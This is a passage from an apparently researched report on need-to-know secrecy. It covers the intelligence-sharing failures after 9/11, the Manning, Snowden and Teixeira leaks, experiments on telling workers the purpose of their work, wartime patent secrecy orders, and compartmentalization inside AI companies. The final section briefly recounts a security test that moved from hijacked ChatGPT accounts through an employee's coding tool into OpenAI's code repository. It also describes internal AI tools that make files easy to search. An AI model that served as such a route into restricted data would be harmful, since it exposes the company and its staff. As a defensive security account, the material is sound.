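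Two members of the committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, also rejected the intelligence director's claim that this failure was unlike the one in 2001. They had taken part in the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks and saw some of the same weaknesses in the new failure, including poor search tools and the lack of anyone with overall responsibility. The NCTC had told the committee that no single organization bore the whole burden of connecting the dots, but the senators replied that Congress had created the center for that purpose.

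Investigators again read the files already knowing what had happened, and the Senate committee acknowledged that the reports had been among thousands of others. The case is still good evidence that access alone is not enough, but it does not show that access had stopped being a problem. In November 2009, seven weeks before the Detroit attempt, Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. According to the House committee's review, reports at the time indicated that Hasan had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, but this information was not available to all agencies.

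The Senate committee recommended giving analysts broader access. A panel led by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, disagreed with one of the committee's recommendations to expand access to counterterrorism information, but the committee stood by it. By then an Army analyst in Iraq had begun copying files from a widely shared network.

### Manning and the Secret network

Chelsea Manning, an Army private with a Top Secret clearance, was an intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. Her work gave her access to the Defense Department's Secret-level network, which hundreds of thousands of people could use. The State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available there after 2001 as part of the move toward wider sharing.

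In early 2010 Manning gave more than 700,000 documents to WikiLeaks, an organization that publishes leaked material. They included about 390,000 military reports from Iraq, some 90,000 from Afghanistan and 250,000 diplomatic cables. She copied files onto rewritable discs in a secure workplace where people commonly brought in music, and nobody there caught her. The Army arrested her in May after she confided in a former hacker, who reported her.

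Her job required some of this access. She later told a military court that an officer had sent the analysts a link to the cables and told them to use the cables in their work. But an analyst studying threats to a brigade in Iraq had no obvious need for a cable from the embassy in Iceland, which was one of the first documents she leaked. If the network had limited her to material on Iraq, she could still have taken a little over half of what she did. A limit on bulk copying would have protected the Iraq reports too, because no analyst needed to carry all of them out on a disc.

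The State Department withdrew its cables from the network in late 2010, so many people who had used them properly also lost access. The Defense Department blocked most of its classified computers from copying files to removable media. In October 2011, President Barack Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a program to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might misuse their access.

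The leak embarrassed the government and exposed people who had spoken to American officials in confidence, but Defense Secretary Robert Gates said in November 2010 that he expected the consequences for foreign policy to be "fairly modest." The number of documents taken is therefore a poor measure of the harm.

### Snowden and the people who run the computers

Edward Snowden worked for private contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii. As a systems administrator, he could reach files that most employees could not, because administrators had to move them, back them up and repair the systems that held them. His work did not generally require him to read the files. George Koval, the Soviet spy at Oak Ridge, had also gained wide access through a supporting job.

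In his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, Snowden says he was the only employee of an office of information sharing. He built a system that automatically gathered documents from several agencies' networks and showed each reader the ones that suited their job and clearance. He says nearly all the documents he later gave to journalists came through it.

Estimates of how many documents Snowden took vary widely. A House Intelligence Committee review in 2016 put the total at about 1.5 million, a figure Snowden disputes. In late 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, estimated that Snowden had given reporters between 50,000 and 200,000. The agency could not settle on a number, which suggests that its records were inadequate.

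In June 2013, the month the first stories appeared, Alexander announced a two-person rule that would require administrators to have a colleague present for certain sensitive tasks. The rule still let administrators do their jobs but made it harder for one of them to steal secrets alone. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully put the rule into effect and had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access.

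Snowden's disclosures also showed that secrecy had protected a program the law did not permit. One of the first documents was a court order requiring a telephone company to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorized collecting such records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice that year. The House review still concluded that Snowden had done great damage and that most of the documents had nothing to do with programs affecting personal privacy. The court's and the review's findings can both be true, because he took far more documents than he needed to reveal that program.

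### Teixeira and "know your why"

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. His clearance and job gave him access to a Top Secret network, and from 2022 he shared material from it with friends on Discord, an online chat service. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he posted photographs of printed documents, some about the war in Ukraine. The authorities noticed in April 2023, after the images had spread to other sites. Prosecutors said he had opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his job. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 he received a 15-year sentence.

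Like Snowden, Teixeira needed to keep the system running but not to read the reports on it. But the Air Force's inspector general reported that Teixeira's unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The unit called this "know your why." The inspector general thought the briefings revealed more than the staff needed to understand the mission, and made colleagues less sure when to challenge someone's need to know.

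Maintenance staff did not need current reports from Ukraine to understand the purpose of their work. Teixeira's supervisors could have said that the network helped analysts protect American forces, much as the managers at Oak Ridge told the calutron operators that their work would help win the war. The reports revealed far more than that and added little to the explanation.

His supervisors saw him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop what they called "deep dives," but he went on reading. The inspector general found that some supervisors had not reported all they knew to security officials, and that the leaks might have ended months earlier if they had. The network had recorded his searches, including several for mass shootings, but investigators used these records only after his arrest.

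In July 2023, after a review of the leak, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered tighter control of Top Secret material, better detection of electronic devices in secure rooms, and a new joint office for insider threats. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

### Why rare leaks matter on large networks

About five million Americans had or were eligible for access to classified information in 2013, and very few of them leaked it on this scale. But even a tiny risk per person adds up across a large network, as it did across the Manhattan Project's workforce. If each of 500,000 users had a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying files for an outsider, the chance of at least one leak in ten years would be more than 99 percent. Vetting alone is not enough, so the network also has to limit how much one person can copy.

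The 2004 act had already called for agencies to control access to individual data and monitor its use continuously, but the systems that Manning, Snowden and Teixeira used let them read or copy far more than their work required. The leaks are therefore stronger evidence against sharing without those safeguards than against the Commission's full plan.

### Learning that a record exists

Intelligence agencies had begun developing a middle course before Manning's leak. In January 2009 the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive that separated discovery (learning that a record exists) from access to its contents. *Information Sharing and Audit Data*, a government page on the policy, describes a "responsibility to provide" information. Staff also have a responsibility to look for information that could help their assigned mission and to request what they find.

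In a system that allows discovery, Ruth, the invented pump engineer, might search for "pump" and "temperature" and find an entry naming a relevant report's subject and the office that holds it. She still could not read the patrol routes, but she could write to that office. The entry has to include enough for her to recognize the report's value without revealing the secret. If a spy could learn from the title alone that the navy patrols a certain sea, the office has to disguise the entry or hide it.

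*Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out the procedure for requests. It shifts much of the burden from the requester to the steward, the official responsible for the information. The requester explains their role and mission in writing, and the steward must accept this as proof of need-to-know unless there is specific information to the contrary. To refuse, the steward must give specific facts showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need, or that a law, court order or the attorney general's guidelines forbid sharing the information.

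Each agency also has a sensitive review board of senior officials, who are normally cleared for all information. They can appeal a refusal and can request material for colleagues even when it is exempt from discovery. Like any coordinators with access to every compartment, they are obvious targets for spies. The director can restrict what particular members see.

An appeal can be slow.

| Step after a written request | Time allowed, in business days | Running total |
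|---|---|---|
| Steward explains a refusal to both agencies' boards | 10 | 10 |
| Requester's board decides whether to dispute it | 5 | 15 |
| The two boards try to agree | 7 | 22 |
| The boards send an unresolved dispute to the director | 3 | 25 |
| A review group checks the file and forwards it | 15 | 40 |
| The director decides | No deadline | More than 40 |

Disputes about legal restrictions can take another ten days. In 2001, the FBI analyst found the cable about Hazmi's flight only 14 business days before the attacks. The guidance allows a faster review for urgent cases, including threats to life, but the requester must already have reason to think the case is urgent.

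Agencies have been moving from lists of names toward rules based on attributes to control who can read a record's contents. They tag each record with its classification, subject and restrictions, and keep a profile of each user's clearance, agency and assignment. Software compares the two when someone tries to open the record. If Ruth moved to the temperature team, a change to her profile could give her access to every record that team may read and remove her access to records for her old job. This is a practical way to apply the principle of least privilege, but it depends on accurate tags and up-to-date profiles. The FBI analyst in 2009 could not read reports meant for her because her profile was wrong.

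Audit logs, which record who searched for or opened what, can reveal a thief who has authorized access. They are hard to use because honest users vastly outnumber thieves. Suppose ten of a network's 100,000 users are stealing documents, and monitoring software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of honest users. It will flag nine thieves and about 1,000 honest users, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will be thieves.

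Searching outside one's assignment is suspicious, but it might also help an analyst connect two cases that nobody had linked. If security officers question everyone who does it, people will learn to search only for what their job obviously requires. Monitoring for bulk copying or unusual printing is less likely to discourage these searches, since an analyst rarely needs thousands of files at once. Such monitoring would have worked better against Manning than against Teixeira, who took far fewer documents.

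### Warnings before 7 October 2023

Israel's inquiries into the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, attribute only part of the failure to restricted circulation of intelligence. In its main internal findings, published in February 2025, the Israeli military chiefly blamed a long-held belief that Hamas did not want a major war and could not carry out a large invasion. Many people who had the relevant intelligence shared that belief. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that a Hamas plan closely resembling the attack had circulated widely among Israeli military and intelligence leaders more than a year before it took place.

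The case for wider circulation rests on the last few hours before the attack. During the night, Israeli intelligence saw that Hamas operatives had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Senior officers and officials of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, discussed this and other signs by telephone but did not put the whole border on alert. Most of the soldiers there received no warning, and neither did the organizers of the Nova music festival a few miles from Gaza. According to Israeli press reports, some officials worried that a visible response would reveal intelligence sources.

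The officials who knew about the signs did not expect an invasion, so passing on their assessment might have changed little. But even a vague warning could have let a local commander wake his soldiers and put them in position, and let the festival's organizers send people home. Israel could have warned them both without revealing how it knew about the phones. An earlier alert would probably have reduced the losses, although the border had far too few troops to stop thousands of attackers.

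### American practice in 2025 and 2026

The American system is still based largely on the 2004 reforms. Congress amended the Intelligence Reform Act as recently as December 2025, and ODNI's current list of directives still includes the 2009 directive on discovery. ODNI's data management directive, *ICD 504*, requires agencies to describe all their data in a shared catalog, though they may keep a separate inventory of data exempt from discovery. *ICD 101*, which sets out the system of directives, lists a directive on tearlines and another called "Write for Maximum Utility."

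These documents set out what agencies must do, but not how often requests succeed or how long they take. The 2009 guidance required the review boards to record the number, outcome and timing of requests and disputes. Regularly publishing even the totals would provide much better evidence than the rules do.

For the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee reviewed the reforms and released its bipartisan report on 31 August 2026. The committee strongly supported keeping the NCTC as an independent center and said that better sharing between intelligence and law enforcement seemed to have helped stop people in the United States who were openly working with foreign terrorist groups. It noted that agencies often have to keep successes secret, while failures become public. This is a fair reason not to judge sharing by its failures alone, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders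 from checking the successes.

The committee was less satisfied with ODNI. The Commission had imagined a staff of several hundred, and several witnesses said the office had grown too large. In August 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard announced cuts to remove duplicated work, including changes to its centers on foreign influence and cyber threats. The center on weapons proliferation and biological threats lost most of its separate role. The committee accepted the case for a smaller office but reported concerns that the cuts might weaken the office's ability to oversee and integrate the agencies' work. Having fewer offices can make responsibility clearer if someone takes over the comparisons the old ones made.

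Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, was more worried. In testimony to the committee in May 2026, published as *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, he warned against treating the absence of another catastrophic attack as proof that the security system was infallible. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him saying that the structure built after 2001 was "diminishing, being dismantled or falling into disrepair." He also called the law that keeps the NCTC from countering domestic terrorism "a dangerous anachronism" because domestic and foreign threats increasingly overlap.

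That restriction protects privacy as well as dividing work between agencies. In 2012, partly because of the Fort Hood and Detroit attacks, the government expanded the NCTC's power to obtain, keep and analyze data from other federal databases. The House committee said it was still an open question whether the government had balanced the center's needs and Americans' privacy correctly. Citizens may reasonably object to the government combining their records even if no official leaks them.

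Former intelligence officials interviewed for *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the country is better equipped to disrupt terrorist plots but still wrestling with the downsides. Kshemendra Paul, who once ran the government's information-sharing program, was more critical, arguing in *On 9/11's 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past* (Paul, 2026) that federal agencies still struggle to share information across organizational boundaries. His former job gives him a stake in the subject, but it also let him see how agencies responded when the law required them to share.

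## Experiments and models on the cost of withheld context

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of withholding context in historical cases such as the Manhattan Project or the search for the September 11 hijackers, because neither effort was repeated with information widely shared. Economists and psychologists have tested parts of the question under better conditions, mostly in ordinary jobs that involved no secrets.

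### Labeling images with and without a purpose

The cleanest test of withholding a task's purpose took place on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for small payments. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 workers there, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to mark objects in images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

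Workers were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group was told that the objects were cancerous tumor cells and that researchers had more images than they could label themselves. The second was told only that they were "objects of interest." The third got the same neutral description and a warning that nobody would record their work. Everyone had to watch an unpaid training video and pass a quiz before starting. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents. Workers could then continue at that rate for as long as they wanted.

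| | Told about tumor cells | Told no purpose | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labeled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the center | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

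After adjusting for country, knowing the purpose raised the share of people who labeled at least one image by 4.6 percentage points and the share who labeled five or more by 8.5 points. Multiplying the participation rate by the average output gives 4.7 images per person recruited in the group told no purpose and 5.7 in the tumor group, a gain of 23 percent.

It did not clearly make people more careful. After adjusting for country, the tumor group's accuracy was only 0.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy showed some sign of improvement among the Americans but none among the Indians. The accuracy figures also leave out everyone who quit before finishing an image.

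The workers who expected their labels to be discarded labeled about as many images as those told no purpose, but their accuracy was 7.2 points lower. This is poor evidence about need-to-know, because these workers knew that nobody would check their work, while a worker who simply isn't told its purpose can still assume that it matters to somebody.

The tumor group's instructions also thanked the workers, so some of the gain may come from feeling appreciated. But some people in the neutral groups guessed the purpose. One participant wrote that they had assumed the objects were cells, much as some intelligence officers worked out that they were helping to plan a hostage rescue. If many others guessed too, the experiment understates the effect of real ignorance.

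### Fundraisers who met a student

The psychologist Adam Grant and his colleagues found much larger gains in a much smaller study (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007, *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*). They followed 39 paid callers who asked a university's alumni for donations, some of which went to scholarships. Seventeen callers read a letter from a scholarship student about how the money had changed his life, then spent about five minutes asking him questions. Twelve read the letter and discussed it among themselves. The other ten worked as usual.

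The university's fundraising office recorded each caller's results for a week before these sessions and for another week a month after them.

| | Weekly minutes on the phone, before and after | Weekly donations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 → 261 | $186 → $503 |
| Read the letter only | 143 → 147 | $252 → $254 |
| Neither | 120 → 179 | $232 → $261 |

The callers who met the student raised 2.7 times as much money as before, while the results of those who only read the letter hardly changed. Both groups learned the purpose of their work, so the benefit seems to have come from meeting someone they had helped. A manager who relaxes need-to-know usually gives workers something closer to the letter than to such a meeting.

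The study also had practical weaknesses. Callers met the student if they arrived for a shift when he was available, and only the rest were divided at random. People who work different shifts may differ in other ways, although the three groups had performed similarly beforehand. Some callers' figures were missing, so the before-and-after tests for the letter group included only seven or eight people. Callers who neither met the student nor read the letter increased their phone time by about half, which suggests how much the weekly figures could change for unrelated reasons.

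A laboratory experiment in the same paper also tested the effect of contact separately from that of information. Thirty undergraduates edited job application letters supposedly written by a student named Eric, and all of them read a page explaining that he needed a job to stay in college. Those who had first chatted with him for about four minutes, without knowing they would be editing his letters, worked for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for the others.

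Grant repeated the fundraising result in *Employees Without a Cause* (2008), a quasi-experiment, which means the researcher did not assign people to groups purely at random. Callers at a public university met a fellowship student who had benefited from their work. A month later they were bringing in more pledges and money, while a comparison group had not improved significantly. In Grant's *The significance of task significance* (2008), callers who read material on the importance of their work outperformed two other groups and their own earlier results. Reading about beneficiaries can apparently help in some circumstances, even though the letter did not. Grant also led the original study, so a similar result from an unconnected team would be more convincing.

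The largest later experiment, *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025), tested a different idea, using a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose." It followed 2,976 office employees of one company for two years after the workshop, with early attendance assigned at random. In a 2024 draft covering 14 countries, Ashraf and colleagues reported that performance improved, mainly because the weakest performers either left or became more productive, and that pay rose by 4 percent.

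Participants spent a day reflecting on important experiences in their lives and on whether their jobs suited their goals. Chicago Booth's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* quotes one of the researchers, Virginia Minni, calling the approach "bottom-up instead of top-down." The company makes consumer goods, which its employees presumably already knew. So the experiment shows that a sense of purpose can matter at work, but not what employees lose when an employer hides what the work is for.

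### How these gains compare with Feynman's

The table compares these results with the speedup at Los Alamos after Feynman told his machine operators what they were calculating.

| Workers | What changed | Measure | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos machine operators, by Feynman's account | Learned the purpose and the meaning of the numbers | Problems finished per month | 9 times |
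| The same operators, by later counts | The same | Problems finished per month | 3 to 4.5 times |
| Fundraisers in the study by Grant and colleagues | Read a letter and met the student | Donations per week | 2.7 times |
| Fundraisers in the same study | Read the letter only | Donations per week | No change |
| Online workers in the study by Chandler and Kapelner | Learned the purpose and received thanks | Images per person recruited | 1.23 times |
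| Office employees in the study by Ashraf and colleagues | Reflected on their own purpose | Pay | 1.04 times |

The operators' gain is larger than any in the experiments, but the two settings are only roughly comparable. The operators could reorganize their work, whereas an online worker who learned about the tumor cells could only label more images or label them more carefully, because the website fixed the method. The online workers, unlike the soldiers at Los Alamos, could also quit whenever they liked, so part of the effect on them was that fewer did.

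Faster machines and a new supervisor also contributed to the operators' gain. The fundraising figure may be too high as well, because the study had only 39 callers. A study that small is likely to distinguish only a very large difference from chance, so small studies that report a clear effect tend to exaggerate it. The two experiments with more than 2,000 people found much smaller effects, though they also measured different things.

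A reasonable guess is that output on simple, voluntary work rises by about a fifth when an employer reveals a purpose that people care about. A tripling of output would need another cause, such as workers using what they have learned to change how they do the job.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

None of these experiments tested what happens when secrecy keeps people from learning what others have discovered. The best numerical evidence on that comes from patents. A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order that an application be kept secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. The inventor received no patent until the order ended and could not tell anyone about the invention without permission. From 1941 the penalties included up to two years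 in prison, and there was no appeal.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports about 11,200 wartime secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered inventions such as radar, code machines and synthetic rubber. The procedure favored secrecy because the Patent Office issued an order as soon as one of four reviewing agencies recommended it, but lifted one early only if all four agreed. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. The office canceled almost all the orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most on nuclear energy.

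Gross measured later invention by counting how many patents up to 1979 cited each earlier one. Patent examiners probably added most of these citations while checking whether an application was new. A citation therefore shows that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, though the later inventor may never have read about the earlier work.

Comparing secret patents with public ones would misleadingly suggest that secrecy helped, because the reviewers had picked the more important inventions to keep secret. Patents that had been secret eventually received about 2.6 more citations than similar patents, which averaged 4.6.

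Gross could solve this problem because most of the orders ended together. An invention filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 was secret for only a few months. He compared each secret patent with public patents from the same year and technical field, then checked whether the gap between them depended on the filing date. If reviewers chose important inventions throughout the war, their choices should have affected early and late filings about equally. He found little sign that their standards had changed. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the government kept them secret after 1945.

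Across all the patents, longer secrecy had no clear effect on whether they were later cited. But it did affect citations to patents from inventors who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. Among these inventors' secret patents, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, after the comparison with public patents. The 1945 filings also received about 65 percent more citations, according to a separate estimate.

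The lack of an effect on the government's contractors may suggest how organizations can limit the damage from secrecy. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so some people who could build on it may have heard about it. But the government was also their customer and wanted the work to continue, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

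Two checks support the idea that secrecy itself reduced later invention. Applications that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. The length of secrecy also made no difference to how often firms cited their own earlier patents, which an order could not hide from them. If lost profits had been the main problem, firms' own follow-up work should have declined too.

The loss was mostly temporary, appearing among patents filed three or four years after the original and then fading. This suggests that the secret ideas went without a round of improvements but were not permanently forgotten. Secrecy mainly reduced a patent's chance of receiving its first one or two citations, and Gross could not detect an effect on its chance of receiving many.

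The orders affected the inventors too. Firms with a larger share of their wartime applications declared secret became more likely to stop patenting in those fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks research itself fell, because large firms could have switched to trade secrets more easily and yet they reacted less.

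The orders also seem to have delayed products. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 technical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in each catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly. Customers may have bought substitutes in the meantime, so the delay does not measure how much the public lost.

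### What the orders kept secret

Gross also checked whether the orders worked. He took 1,143 terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945 and traced them through the full text of other patents and through books scanned by Google. Until 1945, writers used the terms from secret patents no more than those from public ones. Use of the terms from secret patents then jumped, and the difference lasted for at least a decade. The secret inventions were more important on average, so writers would probably have adopted their vocabulary sooner if they had been allowed to read about them.

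This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that the orders kept it out, because military classification and press censorship covered many of the same subjects and also eased around the end of the war. Published books also cannot show what spies had learned.

Nobody has measured the orders' benefit well enough to compare it with the harm they did. That would require knowing what Germany or Japan would have done with the patents had they been published, and whether the two countries had the factories and time to use them. Many of the inventions would have been of little use to either country by 1944, but the Patent Office kept most of the orders in force until the war ended.

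A secrecy order is also harsher than a compartment. It closed an invention to a whole industry and stopped its owner from selling it. Compartments between laboratories probably have an effect in the same direction, but it may not be the same size. Secrecy orders are also far rarer in peacetime. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

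### A model of secret organizations

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008), an economics paper, examines how a secret organization should divide its information, using a mathematical model of a criminal group whose members cannot enforce their agreements in court. Each member has information about himself, such as his identity or evidence of his crimes. If he reveals it to a colleague, the colleague can punish him for letting the group down, so he has more reason to cooperate. But if the police catch that colleague, they can catch him too.

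An example with four members, adapted from Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 draft, shows how the trade-off works. It makes three assumptions:

- The group gains 1 for each member who has confided in somebody. Confiding in a second person adds nothing.
- Each capture costs the group 2.
- The police have a fixed chance of catching each member independently. When they catch one, they also catch everyone who confided in him, everyone who confided in those people, and so on.

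Suppose the police have a one-in-four chance of catching each of the members A, B, C and D. If A confides in B, catching B also exposes A. This adds a capture only if the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A, which has a probability of ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. Since each capture is a loss of 2, the expected loss is 3/8, well below the gain of 1. The same calculation applies if B confides in A, so the two should confide in each other.

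C could now confide in A or in D. Because A and B have exposed each other, the police catch both if they find either. The probability of that is 1 − (¾)² = 7/16, so confiding in A would add an expected loss of 2 × 7/16 × ¾, or about 0.66. Confiding in D, who has no other ties, would add only 0.375, so C and D do better as a separate pair.

The answer changes if C and D are easier to catch. If each is caught with probability p, the expected loss per person is 2p(1 − p) when they confide in each other and 2 × 7/16 × (1 − p) when they confide in A. Confiding in A gives the lower loss once p is above 7/16, or about 44 percent, because C and D are then more dangerous to each other than A and B are together. They are also likely to be caught anyway, so exposing themselves to A adds relatively little risk.

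The table gives the group's total gain compared with nobody confiding in anyone.

| Who confides in whom | 25% chance of capture for everyone | 25% for A and B, 60% for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in each other, C and D in each other | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| A and B in each other, C and D in A | 1.94 | 2.55 |
| Everyone in everyone | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The full model derives the benefit of confiding from a game in which members repeatedly decide whether to help the group to their own disadvantage. Its results follow the same pattern. When members face similar risks, they should either reveal nothing or form isolated pairs. When the risks differ enough, the members most likely to be caught should confide in one or two who are least likely to be caught, and those in between may form separate pairs. In the earlier example of a hundred people who might leak, this suggests choosing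 coordinators who are much less likely to leak than everyone else.

In the model, when spreading their effort evenly would lead the group to form pairs, the police can do better by leaving one member alone and investigating the rest equally. The others will confide in the safe member, and the resulting organization cooperates less well than the pairs would have. Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider police who look for criminal activity rather than for particular people. The group may then protect the person who holds everyone's information by keeping him out of the crimes, which resembles one theory of how the Sicilian Mafia's leadership worked.

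These results depend heavily on assuming that confiding in a second person adds nothing. That is reasonable when the information serves only as a threat, since one person who can punish a member may be enough. It describes research poorly, because a second colleague's findings may be worth more than the first's. Suppose each additional confidant were worth b to the group. With everyone at 25 percent, complete openness creates eight links beyond the four in the separate pairs, so its value rises to 0.53 + 8b. Sharing everything then beats splitting into pairs, which is worth 2.50, if b is above about 0.25, or a quarter of the value of a first link.

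The example also assumes that the group knows each member's risk and that captures are independent. A real organization rarely knows who is likely to betray it, and it might choose a spy as the person everyone confides in. The historical support is mostly anecdotal, such as reports that Italian partisans in the Second World War knew one another only in cells of two or three.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that lawful firms face a similar choice, because a company that tells its staff more may work better but loses more when a rival hires one of them away. A departing employee takes technical knowledge with him rather than exposing colleagues to arrest, and its value to his old employer may have depended on his ability to combine it with other people's knowledge.

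## Need-to-know inside AI companies, 2023–2026

An AI company can lose a trained model or the knowledge of how to make one. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that it uses to produce answers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. The knowledge of how to train a good model cheaply may consist of a small change in a formula or a discovery about which data to use.

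### Files and ideas

Weights are easier to protect because the file is so large. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the company's network limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to send the file. Employees can also use the model through a program that shows them only its answers, so very few people need the ability to copy the weights.

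A training insight may fit in one sentence, which an employee can memorize and take to a rival. The engineers who write the training code also have to know it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code," according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He thought spies were almost certainly targeting companies like his, and he wanted the US government to help. The dollar figure is his own estimate, and his company would benefit from that help.

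A company can still divide its insights among teams. If a company found ten independent ways to cut the cost of training a model by 20 percent each, together they would reduce a $1 billion training run to about $107 million (0.8¹⁰ of the original cost). An employee who knew one of them could save a rival $200 million, while an employee who knew all ten could save it nearly $900 million. But somebody has to write the program that uses all ten, and anyone who tests whether two of them work well together has to know both. These few people are like coordinators with access to every compartment.

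### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting," under which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team (summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). One tented project was o1, a model OpenAI developed in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. The Decoder adds that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had approved a connection, partly to protect its models' weights.

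One person told the Financial Times that under tenting "you either had everything or nothing." Taken literally, this meant that if an engineer on another team needed one test result, a manager had to give her access to the whole project or to none of it. The same person said that OpenAI later began giving more people access to only the parts they needed. That is closer to the principle of least privilege, but it requires managers to make many more decisions about work they may not fully understand. Oppenheimer's compromise at Los Alamos had instead let cleared scientists discuss most of the work inside the fence.

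OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. DeepSeek had not commented on the allegation. Tenting cannot prevent distillation, because a rival can collect the answers as an ordinary customer. OpenAI may have learned from the episode how much its work was worth to competitors, but the episode is poor evidence for separating its teams.

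### The case for tighter compartments

Better evidence comes from intrusions and from how much an ordinary employee could see. In April 2023 OpenAI told its staff, but not the public, that it had been hacked. Fortune (2024) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager, then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. The company said the firing had nothing to do with the memo, and The Information reported that he was fired for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

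Tenting covered particular projects, but much of OpenAI's other code stayed widely available inside the company. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, five people familiar with the company's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. They said anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Its density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo does not contain the weights.

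A shared code store, or monorepo, lets an engineer who changes a piece of code find the other programs that depend on it and fix them at the same time. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that such a store does not isolate projects as separate ones would. It describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, started with a bug in OpenAI's public forum and reached the company's monorepo in less than 72 hours. They took over employees' ChatGPT accounts and used one employee's coding tool to reach the store. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in, and stopped without reading the source code.

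Hacktron's test is the clearest argument for need-to-know here. An intruder with a stolen account can reach whatever the account's owner can, so narrower access would limit the damage even if every employee were loyal.

In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. The filing also says he used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. These allegations have not been proven in court.

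Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said the case showed that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can see. Restricting access to documents would not prevent bugging, though restricting access to rooms might. The alleged searches are better support for the researchers' view, because an assistant that can read all of a company's files will undo any division of them unless it checks what each user is allowed to see.

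The companies have also hired people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia had hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

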